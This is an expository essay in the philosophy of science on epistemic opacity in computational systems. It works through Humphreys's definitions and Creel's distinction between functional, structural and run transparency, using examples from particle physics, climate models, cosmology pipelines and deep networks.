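# Functional, structural and run transparency: three ways of understanding a computational system, and which of them deep networks lack

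## How can a computation be opaque to the people who built it?

Philosophers of science call a computation opaque when people with the skill to follow it and full access to it still do not know how it gets from input to output. Transparency is the opposite. The debate began with computer simulations and now includes machine learning, where engineers build systems whose inner procedure no person wrote down.

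Kathleen Creel opens *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) with the example of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Its detectors register some 600 million collisions a second, and sorting procedures keep about 100 of them and discard the rest. By 2018 a group working on one of the detectors, the Compact Muon Solenoid, was considering deep learning for this sorting. The learned filters were faster than the old ones, but nobody could reconstruct why they kept one collision and dropped another. Some physicists called the change "a nightmare" because they wanted to be able to check whatever was discarding nearly all of their data. Roxlo and Reece, two physicists who studied such classifiers, also complained that they would probably offer little insight into new physics. Creel's sources date from 2015 to 2018, so the example does not show how the collider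 sorts collisions today.

The case is puzzling because the physicists could choose the filter's design and the data it learned from, and could look up every number inside it.

### Programs and networks

A program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n computes an input-output function, which pairs every n with its total, such as 3 with 6 and 100 with 5,050. An algorithm is a procedure for getting from input to output, and several algorithms can compute the same function. One keeps a running total, which takes 99 additions when n is 100. Another multiplies n by n + 1 and halves the result. Code is an algorithm written in a programming language, and programmers can write the same algorithm in many ways.

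A run is one execution of the code on a particular machine with a particular input, and it can go wrong even if the algorithm is right. Suppose a machine keeps only the last sixteen binary digits of every result, so it cannot hold a number above 65,535. For n = 300, the running total correctly reaches 45,150. The shortcut must compute 90,300 before halving it, so the machine drops the higher digits and outputs 12,382.

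Computer scientists define an algorithm as a finite sequence of unambiguous, discrete steps. In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif calls it naive to expect from this definition that computer models would be the most transparent models there are. The expectation holds well enough for the sum above.

It holds much less well for a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers called weights. The simplest kind is the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958. It takes inputs that are each 0 or 1, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. With two inputs, both weights set to 1 and a threshold of 1.5, it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is the logical operation AND. If the threshold is lowered to 0.5, it computes OR.

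A person can pick the values of two weights by hand. Larger networks get their weights through training, in which a learning algorithm written by people runs the network on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights to shrink the error. A deep network stacks many layers of units, and each layer takes in the outputs of earlier ones. A forward pass is one computation of an output from an input, layer by layer.

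People write the learning algorithm and the code that performs the forward pass, but they do not write the weights. Creel distinguishes the learning algorithm from the learned algorithm, which is whatever procedure the trained weights carry out. The distinction is useful because an engineer can know every line of the learning algorithm and have no idea what the learned algorithm is. Still, anyone who has the weights can repeat every multiplication of a forward pass, and *On the opacity of deep neural networks*, an article in the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, allows that in a sense such networks are not opaque at all.

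### Secrecy, lack of training, and mismatch

Many complaints about opaque algorithms are unrelated to this puzzle. Jenna Burrell argued in a 2016 article on machine learning that people were conflating different problems, and Philosophical Disquisitions' *What's happening inside the black box* (2016) sets out the three kinds of opacity she distinguished. Opacity can be intentional, when a company conceals how its system works from the people it affects, and disclosure would remove it. It can come from what the blog calls illiteracy, when only people with technical training could follow the system, and education or a hired expert would solve that. Opacity can also be intrinsic, in which case it would remain even after disclosure and with expert help.

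Burrell traces the intrinsic kind of opacity to a mismatch between "mathematical optimization in high-dimensionality" and the demands of "human-scale reasoning", in words quoted by Creel. Each weight counts as one dimension. Training searches for any combination of weights with a low error, adjusting thousands of them together, or billions in a large language model. Nothing in the search favours combinations that correspond to reasons a person could state. People reason with a few named factors. In Creel's example, a doctor would justify a diagnosis of flu by three or four symptoms, while a trained system reaches the same diagnosis by weighing hundreds or thousands of tiny factors. Greif makes the stronger claim that the demands of optimisation and human interpretability conflict.

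Burrell writes that someone who receives a classification rarely has a concrete sense of how or why it came about. This describes both a rejected loan applicant and the engineer who trained the system, and we need her division of the sources of opacity to distinguish the two. Creel excludes secrecy and lack of training, including the case of a scientist who uses an off-the-shelf software package without understanding it, and reserves "opacity" for what even skilled creators and users cannot understand. Current work still uses the word this way. Herrera, Gama and colleagues (2026), in *From Apophatic Interpretability to Accountable Explainability*, treat opacity as a structural feature of complex models, not a failure of disclosure, and hold that it can persist even in a fully specified, deterministic system.

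But Burrell's mismatch can't fully explain opacity, because it is specific to machine learning. Scientists write climate simulations by hand, and these become opaque to them too.

### Humphreys's definitions

Simulations were the concern of Paul Humphreys, the philosopher at the University of Virginia who gave the debate its vocabulary. In *Extending Ourselves* (2004) he called the relationship between the initial and final states of many simulations epistemically opaque, on the ground that "most steps in the process are not open to direct inspection and verification", a passage reproduced by Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*. ("Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge.) In an article of 2009 he offered a definition for processes of any kind. In slightly plainer words than his:

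- A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if and only if, at t, there is some epistemically relevant element of the process that X does not know.
- A process is essentially epistemically opaque to X if and only if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of those elements.

On this definition, a single unknown element is enough to make a computation opaque to X. A computation can also be opaque when X could check any one element but never all of them. Ten billion additions would be opaque to a person if all of them were relevant. Each is easy to check, but checking them all at one a second, without sleep, would take more than three hundred years.

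Ordinary opacity, which is relative to an agent and a time, is common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, revised February 2026) notes that how printers bind books is opaque in this sense to many people at many times, and it cites the philosopher Ramón Alvarado's complaint that calling a technology opaque in this way identifies nothing distinctive about it. Beisbart suggests that when philosophers call simulations opaque without naming an agent, we should take them to mean opaque to a human being, or to a scientist of average ability.

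Essential opacity results from the agent's nature, so more time or better circumstances would not remove it, and it affects every agent of the same nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats it as a different kind of opacity rather than a greater degree of the ordinary kind. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, calls the ordinary kind "weak" and argues that opacity in general comes in degrees. Humphreys's wording gives this view little support, because by his definition an agent either knows all the relevant elements or does not. A theory of degrees has to add a way to weigh the elements the agent does not know.

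Greif reads "nature" modestly, treating an agent's limits as essential to the extent that the agent cannot realistically overcome them. The agent need not be human. Humphreys considered the possibility of a computer-based science accessible to artificial systems but not to people. *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs*, a June 2026 post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, suggests that a running instance of the language model Opus 4.8 has no insight into its own workings either, so that substituting the model itself for X would not remove the opacity.

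An earlier post, from March, gives a looser definition that is closer to how most people encounter the problem. Crooked Timber (2026) paraphrases Humphreys as saying that a process is opaque when whoever has to make the decision can't survey the steps from input to output in time. On this definition, opacity is largely a matter of the time and effort needed to survey those steps, which can be weighed against the benefit of the output. The post acknowledges that the obstacle may sometimes lie in the process itself, and that human minds are often opaque to one another in the same sense.

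### Which elements matter?

All of these readings depend on the phrase "epistemically relevant element". An element is a part or step of the process, and it is relevant if a person needs to know it for the inquiry at hand. In a simulation, Humphreys takes the elements to be computations. He says that no human can "examine and justify every element of the computational processes" behind the output.

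Beisbart finds two gaps in this. One is that it doesn't specify what counts as knowing an element, or step, of the computation. It might be enough to know that the step occurs, or one might have to know what it does, what its inputs and outputs were, or whether its result was correct. A person can know some of these things without the others, so whether the computation counts as opaque depends on which of them are required.

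The other gap concerns which elements count as relevant, and Beisbart presents it as a dilemma. A climate simulation might yield a rise in sea level of 0.44 metres. If we divide the computation into large steps, such as finding the state of the model at a given date, each step looks relevant. But there are few of them, and scientists examine their results in the output anyway, so the simulation is not opaque. If we divide it into single additions, there are far too many for anyone to know, but it is doubtful that anyone needs to know each one. If the additions are not relevant, the simulation is again not opaque. Humphreys's own remarks support the second part of the dilemma. He grants that leaving out detail can increase understanding, and he compares simulations with scientific instruments, which people use well without knowing much about how they work.

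Humphreys says in a footnote that relevance depends on the type of process. Beisbart replies that the type of process doesn't determine the aim of an inquiry. People bring different aims to the same process, and those aims determine what is relevant. Greif accepts this and says that in many cases there is no universal standard of relevance. Beisbart also points out an awkward consequence. If relevance depends on the agent's interests, a process is no longer opaque to anyone who doesn't care how it works.

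Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed a repair in 2018. They treat a simulation as a justification of its output, and call it opaque if a person cannot survey all the steps of that justification. The idea comes from the philosophy of mathematics. Appel and Haken proved the four-colour theorem using a computer to establish a property of more than 1,000 configurations, and Thomas Tymoczko argued that no mathematician could check such a proof by hand in a reasonable time. The repair avoids the dilemma because nobody can check the whole computation by hand, however one divides it. Beisbart finds the repair too narrow, and would call a method opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

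The collider filter gives some support to Beisbart's side. If a whole forward pass counts as one element, the physicists know its input and result, and if each multiplication counts as an element, they can look up any of them. If they could check every multiplication and found no mistake, they would have the assurance that Durán and Formanek ask for, but they still couldn't say why the filter dropped a given event.

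### The case for giving up

If opacity is essential, demanding transparency seems pointless, and Humphreys accepted this for part of computational science. He meant computationally irreducible processes, where many processes act at once and no description of their interaction is simpler than the interaction itself. Where opacity cannot be eliminated, he wrote in 2004, "we must abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency for computational science". He argued that scientists should improve such models by trial and error and treat what lies between the model and its solutions as a black box.

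Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, reached a similar conclusion in a different way. Modellers build a global climate model over many years from sub-models of the atmosphere, the oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation. Each addition requires adjustments, and some of these are kludges, local fixes that make the program work but have no theoretical reason behind them. Lenhard and Winsberg take understanding the model to mean being able to say how much each sub-model contributes to its successes and failures. They argue that this is extremely difficult or even impossible because the parts have become too entangled, a condition they call confirmation holism. In a passage that Creel quotes, they call such understanding impossible "by any method" for some complex models.

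A later example of this difficulty concerns equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Several models in the comparison project behind the latest report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change produced values outside the range that scientists expected from earlier models. According to *Fixing high ECS models*, working out why is difficult, and on Lenhard and Winsberg's view it may be impossible to trace the error to any particular modelling assumption.

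Some philosophers don't accept that if nobody can trace a computation, nobody could have. Beisbart mentions Newman's 2016 reply that the opacity of simulations is not essential and that better software construction could avoid it. That seems a fair answer for kludges, which programmers might have left out. It is a weaker answer for irreducible processes, which would stay irreducible however well the code was written.

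Giving up transparency also raises the question of why anyone should trust the output. Durán and Formanek hold that scientists can rely on a process without knowing its internals if it mostly gives true results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Alvarado's objection that judging a technical device's reliability requires knowing how it fails. At the collider, for example, a filter's worst mistakes leave no trace in the data unless physicists set aside a sample of what it would discard. Creel agrees that a record of success counts for a good deal, but scientists often can't verify a result except by computing it. Some view of the process is then their best chance of catching an artifact, a result produced by a fault in the computation.

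Humphreys gave up on following the steps between input and output, while Lenhard and Winsberg gave up on crediting or blaming individual parts for the result. Creel thinks they all gave up too early. She divides transparency into knowledge of the algorithm, of its realisation in code, and of the particular run, so losing one does not necessarily mean losing the others.

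## What are functional, structural and run transparency?

Suppose a program averages the temperatures that a weather station records each day. One day it receives 20, 22, -999 and 21, and it returns -234. The station records -999 whenever its sensor gives no reading, and the program treated this marker as a temperature. The three real readings average 21.

A person could look for this fault in the rule that the program follows (functional transparency), in its code (structural transparency), or in the record of that day's run (run transparency). Creel's division resembles the levels at which the neuroscientist David Marr analysed vision.

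### Functional transparency

Creel defines functional transparency as knowledge of "the algorithmic functioning of the whole". This means knowing the high-level, logical rules by which the system turns any input into an output, and so knowing which algorithm the program carries out. The word "functional" can be misleading because people often use it for how the parts of a thing work together, which Creel puts under structural transparency.

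The weather program's rule is to add up all the numbers it receives and divide by how many there are. An average is never lower than its lowest input, so anyone who knows the rule can tell from the output alone that at least one input must have been -234 or less, which is colder than any weather station has ever been. The rule also has no step for missing readings, so the fault will return whenever the sensor fails. But nobody can work out from the rule which reading was missing that day or how the recorder marked it.

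Whether the rule is wrong depends on what the program is for. If it is meant to average any list of numbers, the rule is right and the station sent bad input. If it is meant to find the day's average temperature from the station's files, the rule is missing a step.

People can lack functional transparency because nobody wrote the algorithm. Creel's example is genetic programming, which loosely imitates natural selection. A computer assembles programs from a large pool of fragments, runs them on a task and keeps the most successful. It then swaps parts between them at random, makes random changes, and runs them again. The resulting program may be so long and unintuitive that people know its class of algorithm but not the algorithm itself. Creel reaches a similar conclusion about deep networks.

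Handwritten programs can also be functionally opaque. Creel's example is the kludges, or patches, that Lenhard and Winsberg described in climate models. Nobody can explain such a patch by saying, for example, that it improves the model's treatment of clouds by representing raindrops better, so it doesn't fit into a description of the model's algorithm. A climate model may therefore seem to follow a tidy high-level algorithm even though its patches have changed that algorithm.

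For example, suppose a programmer sees the weather program's figure of -234 and adds a line that returns yesterday's average whenever today's is below -50. This stops the program from returning -234, but the output now sometimes depends on the previous day's data, so anyone who still describes the program as averaging the day's readings is describing a different algorithm. The patch also misses some wrong averages, which the programmer may never notice. At a station with hourly readings, 23 readings of 20 and one of -999 average about -22.5, which is above -50, so the program returns it.

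A single patch is easy to document in a manual. But a general circulation model, which simulates the climate, has several million lines of code, according to Jebeile and Crucifix (2020), and modellers patch it for years. *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* (2018) argues that kludging and tuning are to some extent inevitable in complex simulations, and that they erode the boundaries between modules. If so, good software construction can only partly prevent even the opacity that kludges cause, and Newman's hope that it would prevent opacity is too optimistic.

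### Structural transparency

Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises the algorithm. Creel says that a person must understand how the code "brings about the result of the program", which takes more than being able to read it.

In the weather program, a loop goes through the readings one at a time, adding each to a total and adding 1 to a count. The last line divides the total by the count. A programmer who knows this can see that a repair belongs inside the loop, before either addition. She can also see that if the new line keeps -999 out of the total but still counts it, the program will divide 63 by 4 and return 15.75. This is worse than -234 because it looks like a temperature, and someone who knew only the intended rule, to average the readings that aren't missing, would have no reason to doubt it.

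Programming languages add to the problem because they conceal the machine code that carries out each command. Creel mentions the integration functions that programmers can call from Python, which accept many types of data but may not treat them as the programmer expects. A function can then return a number and no error message, even though it has not done the calculation she wanted. Similarly, in some languages, dividing one whole number by another discards the remainder, so code that looks exactly like the textbook formula for an average would give 21 instead of 21.33 for readings of 20, 22 and 22.

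Creel's main case comes from the Dark Energy Survey, which measures how galaxies cluster and how matter bends their light. She reports that scientists implemented the same model with two standard cosmology packages, CLASS and CAMB, and compared the results. They found coding errors, and also integration errors that cosmologists had been unaware of until then.

The survey's own account, *Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Results* (2017), differs a little. The scientists compared two whole pipelines, chains of programs that use a cosmological theory to predict the quantities the survey measures. One pipeline, CosmoSIS, calls CAMB for part of the work, and the other, CosmoLike, calls CLASS. The first few rounds of comparison exposed coding errors. To bring the pipelines into close agreement, the scientists then had to check finer details, such as how accurately each computed integrals and how it filled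 in values between the entries of a look-up table. The account reports these as problems in the pipelines, so it doesn't support the suggestion that two widely used packages had been misleading the whole field.

The example still supports Creel's main point. The scientists knew the equations and had written or chosen the code, but did not know that the code implemented the equations incorrectly. A disagreement between two final outputs shows that something is wrong but not where, so the team also compared intermediate results, such as distances and growth factors, and varied each of 27 parameters while holding the other 26 fixed. If two pipelines agree on distances but disagree on the next quantity, the fault probably lies in a step between those two quantities. In the end, the remaining difference was too small to affect the survey's conclusions, and the team could use either pipeline. For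 *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 Results* (2021), the scientists validated the two pipelines against each other again.

Agreement can't expose a mistake that both programs share. CLASS and CAMB used the same calibration of a formula for how matter clumps together, so an error in that calibration would have shifted both results equally.

### Run transparency

Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the input data. For the weather program, this means knowing that the third input was -999 and that the sensor had failed. On a day without a failure, the same rule and the same code give the right average.

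Creel's hardware case concerns telescopes that hang from balloons and measure the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation left over from the early universe. At that height, powerful cosmic rays hit the electronics and flip bits, turning a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Experimenters protect their data with circuits that make flips less likely and can detect and repair those that do occur. Inspecting the algorithm or the code would never reveal a flipped bit. In binary, 21 is 10101. If a single flip turns it into 11101, which is 29, the weather program averages 20, 22 and 29 and returns 23.67, which looks like a plausible result.

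Creel's other case is about input data. When they set bond or pass sentence, some courts use computer-generated risk scores that estimate how likely a person is to offend again. These scores often rely on the number of prior arrests. Where police are more likely to arrest people of one race for the same crimes, the scores carry that bias into sentencing. Creel argues that neither the algorithm nor the code would show this bias, and that to detect it, a person has to know how officials collected the data, how it is distributed, and how the software uses it.

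Counting biased arrest data as a case of run opacity stretches the idea of a run. Kearns (2022) says in *Contextual Trust* that run transparency for an AI model would consist in practice of logs of the input data, the hardware and the results. A defendant who obtained these logs would find an accurate count of his arrests and no sign of a problem, because the bias arose when police made the arrests, years before the program ran. The marker -999 is a milder example, since the log contains the number but not its meaning. To cover the arrest data, run transparency would have to include knowledge of where the inputs came from, which a computer can't record just by logging what it does.

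### Tracing, simulating and assigning credit

Other writers had proposed simpler tests of transparency. Creel argues that people could pass these tests and still not know how the whole system works.

Humphreys holds that a complex model becomes transparent when people can break it into modular steps, each acceptable on its own and in combination with the others. He also described opaque computations as too fast for people to follow, and imagined slowing one down until a person could examine every step. Creel replies that speed is not the problem. The weather program finishes long before anyone could follow it, yet anyone can understand it afterwards from its code and logs. Slowing down a very long program wouldn't help, since a person would still have just as many steps to check.

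Her more important objection is that breaking a program into steps is easy and reveals little. Programmers usually write code as functions that each do one job, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, and in principle one can always trace the path of execution. But a person could know what every function does without knowing how the functions interact to produce the result, or how much each contributed to it.

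Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, added a time limit. He calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation needed for a prediction. He also describes this as contemplating the entire model at once, but a person can sometimes do the first without the second. A decision tree makes a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient's blood pressure is over 150. If every path through the tree has 20 questions, the tree contains more than a million questions, but a person has to answer only 20 of them to work out a prediction.

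Creel objects that following one path in this way is not knowledge of the whole. Otherwise a program would count as transparent even if people could trace only the path on which it stops at once with an error message, and nobody would call such a program transparent. Requiring people to trace every path doesn't fix the test. There may be infinitely many possible inputs, and to be sure of covering every path, a person needs a map of how the parts of the code fit together. This map is what Creel means by structural transparency.

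Lipton partly anticipated Creel's objection. He says that simulatability might have two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a prediction. Her objection defeats the second, but it is much weaker against a model small enough for a person to take in whole, and she allows that Lipton's wording may already require such a model. Researchers still use this stricter version. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls a model simulatable if a person can reasonably inspect all of it at once and calculate its output, and its experiments limit the depth of decision trees for this reason. A tree with at most four questions on each path has at most 15 questions in total.

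I think a different example counts more heavily against simulatability as a general test. If the weather program had to average ten billion readings, nobody could do the sum by hand, but people could still know the rule. So a person can have functional transparency without being able to simulate the program.

Lenhard and Winsberg asked for the ability to credit or blame individual sub-models. Creel counts this as a version of structural transparency but argues that it would not be enough. Her comparison is a 1978 model by the economist Ray Fair, in which a strong economy outweighs the other factors and predicts that the party in power will be re-elected. Political scientists can credit the model's success to one component, but they still want to know why the economy has this effect.

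I don't think this comparison works. Fair's model is a short equation, and anyone can see how it gets from economic figures to a prediction. The behaviour of voters remains unexplained, but knowledge of the computation could not explain that. She makes a better argument in her reply to Humphreys, where she points out that a list of how much each part contributed doesn't show how the parts work together.

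Assigning credit may also be less hopeless than Lenhard and Winsberg believed. They blamed what they call fuzzy modularity, which, as *Fixing high ECS models* explains, arises from complex interactions between a model's modules. O'Loughlin (2023) points to cases in which scientists diagnosed errors in climate models despite this complexity, and suggests that they have tacit knowledge of how the models behave. He recommends that they compile known errors to guide later diagnoses. Such tacit knowledge could help a modeller find a fault without enabling her to state the model's algorithm.

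### Can a person have one kind without the others?

Creel claims that each of the three kinds of transparency "can be exhibited without requiring any of the others". By contrast, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, adopts Lipton's three notions of transparency but nests them, so that a model that meets the most demanding one, simulatability, is also decomposable (people can explain each of its parts) and algorithmically transparent.

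Simple cases support most of Creel's claim. The cosmologists knew their model but not how their code had gone wrong, so they had functional transparency without structural transparency. A programmer can know the weather program's rule and code without knowing what input it received last Tuesday. Conversely, a technician can have a full record of the inputs, the machine and the output without ever having seen the code, because the manufacturer has sealed the program.

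The computer proof of the four-colour theorem is a larger example. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) describes Appel and Haken's program as fully transparent in its algorithm and its structure, although people cannot in practice inspect its run.

The claim of independence fails in one direction, because anyone who has structural transparency also has functional transparency. Creel defines structural transparency as knowledge of how the code realises an algorithm. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm the program carries out. Nobody can know how a program realises an algorithm without knowing which algorithm it is, just as nobody can know how a theatre company staged a play without knowing which play it was.

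Creel's argument against Humphreys does not answer the objection. Humphreys expected that people who had broken a model into acceptable steps would also gain an explicit algorithm, and Creel replies that he "does not get two transparencies for the price of one". But by her own account, breaking a program into steps gives only partial structural transparency. Her argument therefore shows that a person can have partial structural transparency without functional transparency, which the objection allows.

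Kearns has a more practical doubt. He thinks that in some settings people could get an acceptable description of a model's algorithm from its source code, but that they are less likely to get the source code from the algorithm, because programmers can write one algorithm in many ways. His doubt concerns how people learn the algorithm, whereas the difficulty comes from the definition and would remain even if no one ever learned an algorithm by reading code.

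The best reply is that Creel also describes structural transparency as an understanding of how the code brings about the program's result, and as knowledge of the relations between subcomponents. Neither description mentions the algorithm, so perhaps a person could understand how the parts produce the result without knowing which algorithm they implement.

This reply is hard to defend for small programs. Suppose the weather program kept no total. Instead, it takes the first reading as its estimate and moves the estimate part of the way towards each later reading, half of the way for the second, a third for the third, and a quarter for the fourth. With the faulty data, the estimate goes from 20 to 21, then to -319, and ends at -234. A programmer could understand every line and not notice that the result is always the average. She would still know the algorithm, because the algorithm is the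 procedure, and would have missed only a simple description of the input-output function.

The reply is more convincing for large programs. Someone who maintains a climate model may know how the ocean and ice modules exchange values, and which results will shift if she changes one of them. She understands much of how the code produces its results, but she may still be unable to state the rules that the whole model follows, because years of quick fixes have obscured them.

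So Creel can keep the independence claim if structural transparency comes in degrees. Someone who completely understood how a program's parts produce every one of its results would have little left to learn about its algorithm, except perhaps a shorter way of stating it. But someone whose understanding is incomplete can know a lot about the structure without knowing the algorithm. This weaker claim is enough for Creel's practical purpose, since nobody completely understands a large program.

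### Which kind does a task need?

That purpose is to let people seek the kind of transparency that a task requires when they can't have all three. To correct one day's temperature, the weather service needs the record of the run. To stop the fault from recurring, a programmer needs to know the code. A researcher who wants to use ten years of published averages needs to know the rule first, because she can infer from it that every day with a missing reading is suspect. Creel analyses two tools for explaining neural networks, LIME and DeepDream, in the same way, and says that each supplies a different kind of transparency.

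The division is still in use. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026), which models the information that people in different roles can get from a system, notes that the usefulness of each of Creel's forms depends on the task. It contrasts Creel's account with its own approach, which covers whether an answer is available to someone but not whether that person could understand it. For Creel, transparency requires understanding, so a log that nobody can interpret would not provide it.

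Creel gives several reasons why people need transparency, besides detecting artifacts. On some leading accounts, a scientific explanation has to identify the parts of a mechanism and the causal relations between them, which can't be learned from inputs and outputs alone. Doctors often decline to use diagnostic programs that give no reasons, even ones shown to reduce errors. She also cites the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since May 2018, which she reads as giving citizens a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them.

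One reply is that opacity does no harm when a network only suggests hypotheses. This reply relies on an old distinction in the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with ideas, and the context of justification, in which they show that an idea is true. An idea can come from anywhere, including a dream or an opaque network, as long as scientists test it by other means.

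A result about knots illustrates this. Mathematicians describe a knot by geometric quantities and by algebraic ones, such as a number called its signature, and they suspected that the two were connected. In work published in 2021, Davies and colleagues trained a deep network to predict the signature from the geometric quantities. It was right about 78 per cent of the time, well above chance, which suggested a connection. The researchers found that three of the geometric quantities contributed most to the predictions, and used them to formulate a conjecture. They found counterexamples to it, revised it, and proved the revised version. The proof doesn't rely on the network, so mathematicians can accept the theorem without knowing how the network made its predictions.

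That seems right, but it depends on having a separate test, and many uses of networks have none. The filter at the Large Hadron Collider, for instance, discards events rather than suggesting them for further study. Opacity can also hinder discovery. If a network steers mathematicians away from a true conjecture, they may never look at it, and then no later proof will expose the mistake.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, go further and argue that people may believe the outputs themselves if the process is reliable. Their view, computational reliabilism, adapts a theory of the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who compared a reliable way of forming beliefs to a reliable espresso machine. A good cup today makes a good cup tomorrow more probable if the machine is reliable, but not if an unreliable machine made it by luck.

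They don't think that a record of success is the only way to establish that a simulation is reliable. Durán and Formanek list four sources of reliability:

- verification, which checks that a program solves its equations correctly, and validation, which compares its results with measurements
- robustness analysis, in which researchers see whether different models agree on a result
- the history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
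- expert knowledge

One example of robustness is a comparison of two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one representing individual people and the other populations and their movements.

A researcher who relies on one of these sources must also be able to say why that source is reliable. For instance, nobody should trust a simulation of neighbourhood segregation if a faulty random number generator sets its starting positions. Each process therefore needs support from another, and Durán and Formanek admit in a footnote that they cannot say where this chain ends.

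*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) extends the theory to deep networks and argues that accuracy alone doesn't make a network reliable. Durán uses the example of a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photographs to classify faces as criminal or non-criminal. It scored 0.954 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which they took as evidence that the original result was sound. Durán answers that people can produce high accuracy by selecting the data and adjusting the settings, and that Ptolemy's model of the planets also predicted well. He adds that transparency might even justify believing that a given suspect is a criminal, since someone could show how the network arrived at its output.

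Creel need not accept this last point. If people could see that the network was basing its output on the curve of a mouth or the distance between the eyes, they would have an excellent reason to reject that output. Transparency lets people evaluate how the network reaches its output, without obliging them to approve of it.

Reliabilism also depends on transparency more than its defenders suggest. Durán and Formanek describe their sources of reliability as external to the simulation, and they rank verification and validation above expert knowledge. But verification includes checking whether programmers implemented the algorithms correctly, which is a structural question, and whether the input data for a particular simulation was correct, which is a question about the run. The cosmologists could answer such questions only by looking at intermediate results inside their pipelines. People may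 well be justified in using a reliable system's results without knowing how they came about, but usually because somebody else has inspected the system.

Without such an inspection, a good record can hide a fault. Suppose the half-repaired weather program, which leaves -999 out of the total but not out of the count, runs for 1,000 days and the sensor fails once. The program is right on 999 days, but on the day of the failure it returns 15.75 instead of 21. A reliabilist would say that its users are justified in believing that result too, and they won't discover the error unless someone checks the code or that day's readings.

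## Is knowing what a system computes the same as knowing its algorithm?

Creel uses "functional transparency" to mean knowledge of the algorithm. The name is easy to misread because "function" often means the pairing of inputs with outputs. A person can know what a system computes without knowing its algorithm, or the reverse. A shopkeeper knows that the till adds up prices but usually doesn't know how. The programmer who followed every step of the weather program's moving estimate without noticing that it always ended at the average knew the algorithm but not what it computed.

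### Marr's three levels

David Marr's book *Vision* (1982) separates knowing what a system computes from knowing its algorithm. It distinguishes three levels at which people can understand an information-processing system, and one of its examples is a cash register.

- **Computational theory**, the top level, covers what the system computes and why. A cash register adds, and addition suits its purpose because a free item shouldn't change the bill and the order of the items shouldn't matter.
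- **Representation and algorithm** covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that lead from one to the other. A register might use decimal digits and add them from right to left, carrying as it goes, or it might use binary digits.
- **Hardware implementation** covers the physical device, such as metal wheels or transistors.

In a footnote, Creel compares functional transparency to Marr's second level and run transparency to his third. Structural transparency, which concerns code, would fall somewhere between them. None of her three kinds of transparency corresponds to his first level.

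For most scientific software this does little harm, since somebody usually decides what a program should compute before anyone writes it. With a trained network, people choose the examples and the measure of error, but these don't determine what the network will do with inputs outside those examples. The physicists at the collider know what their filter is for, but they might not know what it computes or how.

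### Producing outputs and describing them

"Knowing the input-output function" can mean two things. Someone with a sealed copy of the weather program can find its output for any list of readings, but only by running it on one list at a time. Someone who knows that the program averages its readings has a description that covers all the outputs at once, and can infer that no output will exceed the highest reading in its list. The person with the sealed copy can't be sure of this, however many lists she tries.

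A complete description of a function doesn't always let us compute its outputs. For example, "the smallest prime factor of a whole number greater than 1" describes a function completely, but for some 600-digit numbers nobody can find the output in practice.

Neither kind of knowledge includes knowing the algorithm. We can't see the steps inside the sealed copy, and the description "average" fits both the program that adds and divides and the one that keeps a moving estimate.

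People who have a network's weights can compute its output for any input, and unlike the owner of a sealed program they can also see every multiplication. The multiplications and additions of a forward pass are a finite procedure for getting from input to output, so these people could be said to know the algorithm at that level of description. Creel would not count this as knowing the algorithm, because functional transparency requires the high-level rules. "The algorithm" of a system is therefore not well defined until someone chooses a level of description. This also raises the question of when two descriptions are of the same algorithm.

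### When do two programs share an algorithm?

Insertion sort and mergesort can both put the numbers 5, 2, 4 and 1 in order. Insertion sort takes the numbers one at a time and puts each in its place among those it has already sorted. The sorted part grows from (5) to (2, 5), (2, 4, 5) and (1, 2, 4, 5). Mergesort first sorts small groups, here the pairs (2, 5) and (1, 4). It then merges them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two numbers at the front of the pairs.

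Insertion sort and mergesort return the same result for every list, so they compute the same function, but they work differently. On a list of 1,000 numbers, insertion sort can need 499,500 comparisons, while mergesort always needs fewer than 9,000. If the power fails halfway through, insertion sort leaves a sorted front part and an untouched remainder, and mergesort leaves short sorted runs. Someone repairing the list would want to know which method the computer was using.

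This case is clear, but it is hard to find a general rule for when two programs use the same algorithm. In 2001 the logician Richard Shore asked for a precise definition of "the same algorithm". It would group together programs that express one algorithm in different languages, and distinguish between programs that only compute the same function. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no such definition exists.

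One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The modern version divides and keeps the remainder. For 21 and 6, the first division leaves remainder 3, and dividing 6 by 3 leaves remainder 0, so the answer is 3. The version closer to what Euclid wrote repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger until they are equal, so (21, 6) becomes (15, 6), (9, 6), (3, 6) and finally (3, 3).

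The subtraction version takes more steps than the division version, but a child who can't divide could carry it out. Most mathematicians still call both the Euclidean algorithm. On a very simple machine that represents 6 as six strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the two versions become the same program. Someone who had only that program couldn't tell which version its author had in mind.

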